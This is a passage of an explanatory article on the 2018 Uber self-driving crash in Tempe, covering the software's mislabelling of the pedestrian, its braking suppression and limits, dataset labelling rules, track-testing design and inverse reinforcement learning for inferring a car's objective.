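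Keeping the history might not have been enough. The NTSB's timeline lists only changes, so the label "bicycle" and the prediction "along the left lane" apparently stood from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact. Herzberg walked nearly two metres sideways in that second, and the software's prediction did not change even as it built up a history of her movement. Most likely, the software gave more weight to the goal it assigned to bicycles than to the movement it had measured. This is an inference from the timeline, and the NTSB cautions that path prediction drew on many more factors than the timeline includes.

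At 1.5 seconds the software changed its label for Herzberg back to "other" and planned to pass on her right, treating her as a stationary object. She was walking to the right, so the plan would have taken the car across her path. Three tenths of a second later the software labelled her a "bicycle" again. By then she was fully in the car's way and it could no longer steer round her. The software now treated this as an emergency, but it still predicted the path of a bicycle in the car's lane and never predicted that of a person crossing.

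Journalists simplified this part of the story. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* went further, stating that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The confusion is understandable, because the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, contains a sentence that gives the missing crosswalk as the reason the software never classified the victim as a pedestrian, and the final report repeats it.

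Both documents also explain that the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian and could measure their speed, so the label can't have been limited to crosswalks. The final report states more clearly that the software could identify pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of jaywalking. The published record therefore explains why the software did not anticipate a pedestrian crossing there, but not why it failed to label Herzberg a pedestrian. She was pushing a bicycle at night, which may have made her harder to classify, but the NTSB did not identify the cause of the error.

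### One second without braking

Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s², or about 0.71 g, and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³. The rate at which acceleration or braking changes is called jerk, and passengers feel high jerk as a lurch. The car itself could brake harder. Tempe police measured an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road.

If avoiding a collision would take more than either limit allowed, the software classed the situation as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. It held back its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The system did not alert the operator when that second began, although IEEE Spectrum reported that it did. If the danger remained after one second and the car could still avoid a collision within the limits, it braked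 up to those limits. If the car could not avoid a collision within them, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the speed of impact.

Action suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. The alert sounded, and the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. In the braking-threshold formula, this concern corresponds to the harm from needless stops. The concern was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with the system driving, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not report how many of those 25 followed a needless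 stop, so the figure shows only that rear-end crashes were a real risk for this fleet.

Worry about false alarms is a weaker reason for the rule against braking hard to lessen a crash, because by the time that rule applied, the software had spent a second checking the hazard and still detected it. The rule also meant that the car would brake as hard as it was allowed to for a person it could avoid hitting, but only gently for someone slightly closer whom it could not avoid. The NTSB concluded that this part of the design had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

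### How much room the car had

The NTSB did not publish a stopping distance for Uber's braking limits, but anyone can calculate one. The figures that follow are the author's own. Let *v* be the starting speed, *a* the maximum braking, *j* the maximum jerk and *t* = *a*/*j* the time the car takes to reach full braking. The stopping distance is

*vt* − *jt*³/6 + (*v* − *jt*²/2)² / 2*a*

At 45 mph, *v* is 20.1 metres a second. The car takes 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and covers 26 metres in that time. It then takes another 16 or 17 metres to stop, for a total of about 42 metres.

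When the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. It could have stopped short of her within its ordinary braking limits, so action suppression would not have applied. This remained possible until about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software was still predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. When it recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

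The next table gives the speed at which the car would have reached Herzberg if it had responded differently at that point.

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
|---|---|
| What happened: braking suppressed | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking within Uber's limits | About 35 mph |
| The same, with the jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| Full 0.92 g at once | Stops about 1.5 m short |

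Accounting for the car's gentle slowing for the turn lowers the second figure to about 31 mph. The last row is optimistic, because real brakes take time to build up force, and a lag of a tenth of a second would use up the margin.

Action suppression has attracted most of the criticism, but by this calculation removing it would have made only a modest difference unless Uber had also raised the jerk limit. With the limit at 5 m/s³, the braking force would still have been increasing when the car reached the pedestrian. Someone looking for the setting that mattered most in the final second could easily have overlooked the jerk limit, because engineers usually limit jerk to make a ride smooth.

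The car could have missed her without stopping, because slowing down would have given her time to walk clear. Volvo simulated the crash with its factory-fitted emergency braking, using 20 variations of her speed and direction. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 cases the car missed her, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

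That system could not help Herzberg because Uber's design switched it off whenever the automated system was driving. The two sets of radars could have interfered with each other because they used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

### Was she dismissed as a false alarm?

In May 2018, seven weeks after the crash, the news site The Information reported that Uber had found the cause. Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona*, wrote that, according to the report, the car had detected Herzberg but decided it did not need to react right away. According to two unnamed sources in the report, which Phoenix New Times quoted, Uber had tuned the software to react less to harmless objects so that passengers would have a smoother ride, and "the tuning went too far". The software that recognises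 and labels objects had probably worked properly.

The NTSB's timeline supports part of this. The sensors detected Herzberg nearly six seconds before impact, and the software failed to act on the detection. But the software mislabelled her throughout, changing the label repeatedly.

The timeline also shows that the software kept tracking an object in her position and never dismissed her as a false alarm. It failed to brake because it predicted that the object would stay out of the car's path. Uber's concern about false alarms affected the outcome only through action suppression in the last 1.2 seconds, when it was too late for an ordinary stop. The NTSB did not publish the software's detection thresholds, so Uber may have tuned other parts of the system in the way the sources described, but the timeline can be explained without that. Uber did not dispute the story, but it refused to discuss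 any specifics during the investigation, so its silence is weak confirmation.

The claim about smooth rides has better support, though it concerns braking, not the detection of Herzberg. Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees in 2018 and saw internal emails. A product document from November 2017 gave engineers a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own.

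The engineers cited safety, writing that emergency manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. One employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. The order of the two emails is suggestive, but safety and comfort motives would have produced the same setting, so no amount of crash data could distinguish them. The email also describes a broader ban than the one-second delay in the NTSB's account, so the software may have changed again before March.

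The failure to label Herzberg a pedestrian was a recognition error and is not evidence of the priority the system gave pedestrians. Discarding the tracking history was a design decision, but it looks more like a mistake than a trade-off because nobody has suggested that Uber gained anything by it. Action suppression counts as a priority here because engineers chose it, wrote it down and accepted later braking in return for fewer false alarms.

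The missing goal for jaywalkers is harder to classify. Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. It trained its operators with motorised dummies that did so, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber evidently accepted the gap in the software because it expected a human to cover it. That was a decision about what to build first and which risks to leave to the operator. An auditor could have found it by asking for the list of goals and comparing it with the training manual.

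### The operator and the company

The NTSB identified the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five.

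An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. Four nights later, under the same lighting, a police officer driving the crash car could see from 194 metres away a colleague in dark clothes standing at the roadside with a bicycle. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

The agency also found that Uber's weak safety culture had contributed to the crash. The self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no operational safety division or safety manager, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*. The unit filmed its operators but rarely checked the video. The checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings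 before the crash.

Fortune (2018) reported that a manager, Robbie Miller, had emailed executives days before the crash to warn that backup drivers lacked proper training and that cars were "routinely in accidents". According to Uber's crash records, though, another vehicle had struck the test car in 33 of the 37 earlier incidents.

In September and October 2017, Uber went from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The email that took emergency manoeuvres away from the software followed in November. Within about two months, Uber had removed the colleague who might have kept the operator alert and made that operator its main protection in an emergency. Reading the braking code alone could not have shown how dangerous it was, because the danger also depended on the person in the driver's seat.

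The NTSB listed two further contributing factors. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's transportation department had not supervised the testing adequately. Neither factor concerns how the software was designed to respond to a person in the road.

### Who supplied the evidence

Almost everything the public knows about the labels came from Uber. The company was a formal party to the investigation, along with Volvo and the Arizona transportation department. The group responsible for the NTSB's technical report consisted of one NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and an adviser from Volvo. Uber gave investigators a summary of the relevant data and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The investigators built the timeline themselves from the playback.

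Investigators could check some of Uber's data independently. Volvo's control modules had also recorded the car's motion, and the speeds matched Uber's. Police obtained the operator's records from the streaming companies, which showed that a television show had been playing on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. Data from the tablet contradicted her, but Uber supplied that data.

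No second recording existed for the labels and predicted paths. There is no sign that Uber altered them, and a company trying to protect itself would hardly have invented such a damaging record. However, the published version gives only the label the software assigned at each moment. Classifiers commonly calculate a score for every label, and those scores would show whether "pedestrian" had been a close second or had scored far lower. If it was close, a small adjustment might have been enough, while a score near zero would point to a serious gap in the training data or the sensors.

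### Uber's changes and its simulation

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed all the features described above. The software now kept an object's tracking history when the label changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had shortened action suppression in stages and then removed it. The car would now brake hard to lessen a crash it could not prevent, and the jerk limit had risen from 5 to 20 m/s³.

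Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority. After that, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's system was driving. Uber again put two people in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber also set up a separate safety department.

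At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software to estimate what the technical changes would have done in Tempe. Uber reported that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It began to brake more than four seconds before impact and avoided the crash. The result is plausible because the author estimates that the car was still about 76 metres away four seconds before impact, nearly twice the distance it needed to stop even under the old limits.

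This result is weak evidence about which change mattered, though. The September version combined the new handling of tracking history and jaywalkers with other changes that the NTSB does not describe. At least one of those must have improved the labelling, since the old software never produced the right label from the same scene. Uber's engineers had also had six months to study this crash, so the result does not show that the software would have coped with a different person pushing a different object. To separate the causes, someone would have to replay the same data with one change at a time, and the NTSB reports no such test.

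Uber also told investigators that removing action suppression had not led to more false alarms, but the tests covered speeds only up to 25 mph. At that speed, a car needs less than half the stopping distance it needs at 45 mph, so the software has less need to react to distant and uncertain objects. Uber had introduced the delay for cars that drove at up to 45 mph, and the slower tests could not show whether removing it would have caused more false alarms at 45 mph.

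## Testing from outside how a system recognises people

Investigators could read the labels that Uber's software gave Elaine Herzberg only because Uber handed over the data. A tester without that access can study how developers train software to recognise people, and can watch how a car responds when a dummy crosses in front of it. The training material is the better place to start, because if the class list has no category that fits some people, the tester knows in advance where errors are likely.

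### Labelling rules in public datasets

A detector, the part of the software that finds and classifies objects, learns from labelled examples. Annotators draw a box round each object in thousands of recorded scenes and choose its class from a fixed list. They follow written rules for awkward cases, such as a person pushing a bicycle.

Waymo releases some of its recordings to researchers as the Waymo Open Dataset. Waymo's box labels have four classes: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reprints the official rules for pedestrians. A person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, and annotators leave the bicycle out of the box. Someone riding a kick scooter, skateboard or Segway is also a pedestrian, but the box includes the device. The rules do not mention wheelchairs.

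The nuScenes dataset comes from Boston and Singapore and has 23 classes, including wheelchairs and "personal mobility", which covers scooters. Its standard detection task has only ten. According to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the dataset's creators merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 boxes. The box counts in *data card nuScenes* suggest that rarity alone did not determine which classes were removed. The creators merged police officers (727 boxes) into the pedestrian class but removed wheelchairs (503) and personal mobility (395), so they judged police officers, but not wheelchair users, similar enough to other pedestrians to merge.

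That decision can affect what a detector learns, because ordinary training treats anything without a label as background. Unless developers take special care, training on the ten classes penalises a detector for reporting a wheelchair user.

The older KITTI dataset, recorded in Germany, leaves more to the annotator. *The KITTI Vision Benchmark Suite*, by Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, lists eight categories, including "Pedestrian", "Person (sitting)", "Cyclist" and "Misc", which covers Segways, but gives no rule for a pushed bicycle or a wheelchair. *SemanticKITTI* (2019), which adds labels to KITTI's laser data, contradicts Waymo's rule by counting anyone standing within arm's reach of a bicycle as a bicyclist. Its annotators would have labelled Herzberg a bicyclist, whereas Waymo's would have labelled her a pedestrian.

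Many developers pay another company to do the labelling. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *nuScenes Revisited* that Scale AI, which labelled the nuScenes dataset, did not document its quality checks. Scale's *Private Docs Introduction* describes the general set of labels it offered customers, which is separate from the nuScenes instructions. That general set classes a person pushing a bicycle as a "pedestrian with object" and uses one box for both.

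| Labelling rules | Person pushing a bicycle | Wheelchair user | Person on a kick scooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Dataset, boxes | Pedestrian, bicycle left out | No rule listed | Pedestrian, scooter included |
| *nuScenes*, detection task | No combined class | Removed | Removed |
| Geiger and colleagues, KITTI | No rule listed | No rule listed | No rule listed, but Segways are "Misc" |
| *SemanticKITTI* | Bicyclist | No rule listed | No rule listed |
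| Scale, general menu | Pedestrian with object | Pedestrian with object, or wheelchair | Pedestrian with object, or wheeled pedestrian |

Other projects also differ in how they label people. *InfraParis* (2023) and *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) both class wheelchair users as riders, alongside people on bicycles and motorbikes. An example specification in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) also classes them as riders, but adds a tag so that the software can make an exception when it predicts their speed. *MicroVision* (2026) labels a person pushing a bicycle as two objects, a pedestrian and a vehicle.

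### How a rule affects what the software learns

The speed exception matters because software may learn to associate each label with a typical speed. In *nuScenes*, moving pedestrians average 1.3 metres a second and moving bicycles average 4. A simple model that relied on those averages would predict that a person walking a bicycle will travel about three times as far if they are labelled "bicycle" rather than "pedestrian". A better model would use the person's own speed, provided it had a record of their earlier positions.

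Some labelling rules interrupt that history. Under Scale's general menu, when a cyclist gets off and starts to walk, annotators end the cyclist's track and begin a new one for a "pedestrian with object". nuScenes checkers confirmed one class for each whole track, because an object's class in that dataset does not change over time. Neither convention forces the finished software to discard old positions when a label changes, as Uber's software did. But a tracker trained on such data has few examples of the same person changing from rider to walker, so testers should include a dismounting cyclist.

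What the annotator includes in a box can also change a detector's score. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* accepts a pedestrian detection only if the area shared by the detector's box and the annotator's box is at least 50% of the total area they cover. Suppose a person 0.6 metres wide stands beside a bicycle 1.8 metres long, seen from the side, and the detector draws a perfect box round the person alone. The overlap is 100% if the annotator also boxed only the person, but about 33% if the annotator boxed the person and bicycle together, in which case the same detection counts as a miss.

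A dataset's written labelling rules are only a guide to its actual labels. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* found that Waymo's labels often break Waymo's own rules, so it used a hand-selected set of images whose labels complied. A detector trained on the full dataset learns the annotators' habits, including their mistakes.

Public rules are an even weaker guide to a commercial car, whose developers may use a private class list. Waymo's public labels put scooter riders and walkers in one class, but its *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) calls it important for the driving system to tell them apart, because scooter riders look like walkers and can move much faster. The private list is therefore probably more detailed than the public one. Testers can still use the public rules to choose which kinds of people to try on a track,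 namely those whom different annotators would put in different classes.

### What detector scores leave out

Researchers can run open detectors on these datasets and count the errors. None of the detectors described here is the software in a commercial car.

The clearest breakdown by class dates from 2020. *nuScenes* reports average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more real objects with fewer false alarms. A lidar-only detector scored 68.4 for cars, 59.7 for pedestrians and 1.1 for bicycles. A camera-only detector scored 47.8, 37.0 and 24.5. Detectors have improved greatly since then, and the best entry on KITTI's car ranking now scores 98 at moderate difficulty. The 2020 figures are out of date, but they still show how much a score depends on what researchers count.

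The lidar detector's score for bicycles rose from 1 to 30 when the researchers counted only those on roads and pavements. The bicycles elsewhere were probably parked and partly hidden, which made them hard to find but also less important to a driver. The overall score was a poor guide to how well the detector would find a bicycle crossing the road.

Night scores need similar care. In the same tests, performance across all classes fell by 36% at night for the lidar detector and by 55% and 58% for two camera detectors. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness itself can hardly explain its drop. The researchers note that night scenes contain few objects and that annotators find it harder to label what they cannot see well. Some of the cameras' drop presumably has the same causes, so attributing all of it to darkness would overstate how much darkness impairs them.

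The more recent *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* tested a labelling tool, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to outline every pedestrian in 101 Waymo images from 55 scenes, following Waymo's rules. On a single pass, the model found about 80% of the pedestrian area in an average image, and about 81% of what it marked was correct. With a second model checking its work, the figures rose to 85% and 91%. Even then, in one scene, it corrected one cyclist it had mistaken for a pedestrian but missed another. Each call to the model took about 1.1 seconds, which is far too slow for driving, so the result shows how hard the rules are to apply but doesn't measure how often a car would fail.

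Benchmarks can almost completely hide a detector's errors on children. *nuScenes* merges children with adults, construction workers and police officers into one pedestrian class. According to *data card nuScenes*, children make up 2,066 of about 220,000 boxes in that class, or 0.9%. If the test scenes have the same mix, a detector that missed every child could still find 99% of pedestrians. Missing every wheelchair user would not lower its score at all, because the task does not include them. To get an error rate for children, testers have to separate them from adults before scoring.

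Benchmarks can also exclude hard cases before scoring begins. Under Waymo's rules, annotators leave an object unlabelled if they cannot tell from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. The EuroCity Persons annotators marked people shorter than 20 pixels, and doubtful cases, as regions to ignore. KITTI scores only people at least 25 pixels tall, which with its cameras means an adult within roughly 50 metres. Uber's car, travelling at 45 mph, needed about that distance to stop. The published error rates therefore cover people who were fairly close and whom an annotator could make out, so they probably understate the errors on people in the dark.

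Newer datasets fill some of the gaps. *PMMA* (2026), from Polytechnique Montréal, has nine categories of pedestrian with mobility aids, including a person pushing an empty wheelchair. The researchers recorded it in three sessions on one day with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. A detector that learned to recognise those seven devices might score well on the dataset and still miss a different model of wheelchair.

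### Building a track test

An outsider cannot run a closed system's detector on a dataset of images, but can test the whole car on a track. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, test how well new cars brake automatically for people. In a typical run, a motorised platform moves a soft dummy into the car's path while instruments record the car's speed and position. Scenes include an adult crossing the road, a child emerging from behind parked cars and an adult walking along the roadside, and both organisations run some of them in the dark. Euro NCAP also uses a dummy on a bicycle. The ratings depend on whether the car avoids the dummy or, if it hits it, how much the car slows first.

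These tests focus on common crashes and let buyers compare cars. They rate emergency braking as a backup for a human driver, so a good rating does not show how a car behaves when its automated system is driving. Testers can adapt the equipment to simulate a person pushing a bicycle, as Thatcham Research did when it restaged the Tempe crash.

The important comparison is between the same dummy with and without the bicycle. The tester starts from an easy scene and changes one factor at a time:

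| Factor | Starting scene | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | Straight across the road | Diagonally; along the road |
| Car's speed | 40 km/h | 25 km/h; 60 km/h |
| Light | Daylight | Street lamps; headlights only |
| Place | Marked crossing | 100 metres from any crossing |

The table gives eight scenes, the starting one and seven variations. Testing each with and without the bicycle makes 16 conditions, and running each condition ten times makes 160 runs. If adding the bicycle makes the car brake for the dummy 3 metres later in daylight but 15 metres later under street lamps, the bicycle matters more in poor light, which a daylight test alone would have missed.

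Changing one factor at a time can miss a failure that occurs only when several factors combine. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle at night where there was no crossing. A car might cope with any two of those conditions and fail with all three. Testing every combination in the table would take 1,080 runs. Adding only a few combinations that resemble known crashes would take far fewer.

The tester should include some runs without a dummy, to reveal any slowing that has another cause, such as the turn Uber's car was planning in Tempe. Mixing the order of the runs prevents a change in the weather or sunlight from being mistaken for an effect of the bicycle. The tester should also vary the dummy's clothes and the bicycle, because a developer can buy the standard dummies and train the software on them.

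Testers should take local streets into account when choosing scenes. Waymo's 2022 collision tests at first used scenarios from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Waymo then found that its cars met scooter and skateboard riders eight to nine times as often in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix as in Chandler, and met close, fast ones 17 times as often. The Chandler scenarios did not adequately cover riders who start along a crosswalk and suddenly leave it, or who travel the wrong way along the road. Waymo was testing its own system, but an outsider who used one city's scenarios for another would have the same problem.

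Outside testers are limited by which cars they can get. Anyone can buy a Tesla and test it on a track, but Waymo does not sell its robotaxis, and pushing a dummy in front of one on a public street would endanger its passengers and other drivers. A controlled test of a robotaxi therefore needs the company's cooperation.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a car fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

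(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system has no failures in *n* runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in twenty.

| Clean runs | Failure rate could still be as high as |
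|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first two rows use the exact formula because the shortcut is too rough for small numbers. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

Even 300 clean runs would be weak evidence of safety on the road. If a fleet met people pushing bicycles 100,000 times a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures. To show a rate below one in a million, a tester would need three million clean runs, more than anyone could do on a test track.

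The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and drawn from the conditions the tester cares about. Three hundred crossings by one dummy on one track on one dry afternoon are closer to a single trial repeated 300 times. They put an upper limit on the failure rate in that scene, but not in rain or for a taller person with a cargo bike.

A tester can learn more from each run by measuring the car's distance from the dummy when it first slows, instead of recording only a pass or a failure. If that distance has a standard deviation of 3 metres between runs, ten runs with the bicycle and ten without are enough to detect an average difference of about 2.7 metres, even if the car never hits the dummy. Track tests are therefore much better for detecting differences in how a car treats two people than for showing that it rarely fails.

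### Why a stop does not reveal the label

A car that stops for a person may still have labelled them wrongly, since an unknown object standing in the lane is also a reason to brake. Uber's car could have avoided Herzberg while labelling her a bicycle if the software had predicted that the bicycle would cross, and a track test would have recorded a pass. A stop may also come from a separate emergency system, as in Motional's test with the cyclist.

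A car that hits the dummy may have correctly labelled it as a pedestrian. The software might have predicted that the person would wait, or it might have predicted the crossing and braked too late. Finding out whether a late response comes from poor recognition or low priority requires tests that vary how disruptive stopping would be, as well as the person's appearance.

A tester can better infer which label the software assigns by using scenes in which different labels imply different movement. For example, the tester could place a motionless dummy at the kerb, first alone, then holding a bicycle, then sitting on it. If the car slows earlier for the seated rider, the software may predict that a rider will enter the road faster. To check whether the rider's larger outline is the cause, the tester could replace the bicycle with a board of the same size. A consistent difference would show that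 the software distinguishes the scenes, but not which labels it assigns. An end-to-end model might respond to the bicycle without using any label.

Filming the dashboard is not enough to establish how the system recognises people, because the display, like the generated video in version 15 of Tesla's FSD, may not show what the planner uses. The display is incomplete if the car brakes for a dummy that never appears on it. If the dummy appears and the car drives on, some part of the software has detected it, but the planner may have received different information, or the same information with a prediction that the dummy would stay out of the way.

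## Inferring the objective from how the car drives

A tester who has measured how a car slows for dozens of dummies may want to calculate the trade-offs behind those measurements, such as how many seconds the car will delay to avoid passing close to a person. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a given reward to produce behaviour. The inverse method recovers penalties equally well, since they are negative rewards.

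### From driving to costs

The analyst first assumes a form for the cost function, usually a weighted sum of measurable features of a path:

cost = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses speed, acceleration, jerk, the gap to the vehicle ahead, sideways distance and the probability of a collision as features. The analyst can measure these features but does not know their weights, so a computer guesses the weights, works out the driving they imply, compares it with the observed driving and adjusts the weights, repeating this until the two match.

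Working out the implied driving requires a rule that connects costs to choices. The most common rule is the maximum-entropy form:

*P*(path) = exp(−cost) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of exp(−cost) over all the candidate paths, so the probabilities add up to 1. The lowest-cost paths are the most likely, but the driver sometimes takes one with a slightly higher cost, which lets the method handle imperfect drivers.

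Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist and can either wait for six seconds or squeeze past with less than a metre of clearance. Let *c* be the penalty for a close pass and *d* the penalty for each second of delay. If the first guess is *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.1, the car would wait 60% of the time. In 100 real encounters it waited 80 times, so the guess predicts too many close passes, and the computer raises *c*.

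Four waits for every close pass means exp(*c* − 6*d*) = 4, so *c* − 6*d* = 1.39. Many pairs of weights satisfy that equation, so the analyst needs another scene. If the car waits half the time when the delay is 12 seconds, then *c* − 12*d* = 0. Together the equations give *d* = 0.23 and *c* = 2.77, so the car treats one close pass as equivalent to 12 seconds of delay.

Driving software may be more consistent than that. If the car always waited six seconds and never waited twelve, the analyst would learn only that the exchange rate lay between the two. More scenes would narrow the range but not reveal the size of the weights, since only their ratio affects the car's choices.

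*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a planner in a Volkswagen prototype. In each planning cycle, the planner generated a large set of possible paths, and the researchers located the human driver's path among them. They then adjusted the weights until the average features of the paths the planner favoured matched the features of the human's path. The learned weights produced driving closer to the human's than the weights experts had tuned by hand.

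That experiment was easier than an outsider's task. The researchers had built the planner, so they knew its features and candidate paths, which an outsider would have to guess. They had also switched off object recognition and recorded only static surroundings, so the weights don't show how the car would treat a pedestrian.

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a developer who wants to imitate a driver can use any weights that produce good driving, but someone who wants to know what the driver is trying to achieve needs the correct weights.

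### Different objectives, same driving

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem of inferring an objective from behaviour in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) and acknowledged that it has no unique answer. For example, a cost function of zero is consistent with anything a car does, because it makes all driving equally good. A 2026 textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, still describes the problem as "inherently ill-posed" because several rewards can lead to the same best behaviour.

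One family of equivalent rewards has a simple formula, called potential shaping:

*R*′ = *R* + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here *R* is the original reward for moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′, and *γ* is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. Φ assigns each situation a number, which can be anything as long as it is zero at the end of the trip. The car gains each situation's number on arrival and loses it on departure, so over a whole trip all the numbers cancel except the one for the starting point. That number is the same for every path, so their ranking does not change.

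Suppose *R* deducts 10 points when the car draws level with a cyclist less than a metre away. If Φ is 10 in that position and 0 everywhere else, and *γ* is 1, the new reward deducts nothing for drawing level and 10 points for leaving that position. Someone reading the new reward might conclude that the developers wanted the car to stay beside cyclists, but both rewards produce the same driving.

More data cannot remove this ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which rewards remain possible after an observer has seen unlimited behaviour. If the driver follows the maximum-entropy rule, the observer cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same.

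The second kind of change matters more to an auditor. Suppose that squeezing past a cyclist leads to contact 1% of the time. One reward deducts 100 points for contact, and another deducts 1 point for every close pass, whether or not the car hits the cyclist. Both deduct an average of 1 point per close pass, so a car optimising either reward makes the same choices, although only the first reward penalises hitting the cyclist.

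### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues accept that it makes no difference which candidate objective is correct when all the candidates lead to the same outcome in the intended use. Someone who only wants to predict how this car will drive on the same roads in the same conditions can pick any of them, since they all imply the same driving.

The reply fails when conditions change. Suppose a car loses 3 points by waiting behind the cyclist. On a dry road both cars squeeze past, because that loses them only 1 point. Rain then raises the chance of contact to 5%. For the car with the contact penalty, the expected loss from squeezing past rises to 5 points, so it waits. The other car would still lose only 1, so it squeezes past. Nobody could have predicted this difference from dry-weather data, however much they had.

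Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's possible outcomes have different probabilities where the car is observed and where it is used, the observed driving may put essentially no limit on the inferred reward. Their proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, as a penalty for crashing does.

Situations the car never enters cause a similar problem. If a car always slows to walking pace outside a school, an auditor cannot tell from its record what it would do if a child ran out while it was travelling at 50 km/h. When a driver always takes the best available action, the rewards in unvisited situations could have almost any value that does not make entering them worthwhile. A competent car rarely comes close to hitting anyone, so ordinary driving reveals very little about the penalty for doing so, which is the weight an auditor would most like to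 know.

Testing the car in varied conditions helps narrow down its objective. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining behaviour from several environments reduced the ambiguity. In the cyclist example, testing the car on a track for a single wet afternoon would distinguish the two rewards.

### Goals and flawed planning

These results assume that the analyst knows how the car turns its objective into driving. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered the case where the analyst lacks this knowledge and must infer both the goal and the decision process, including any bad habits, short-sightedness and false beliefs.

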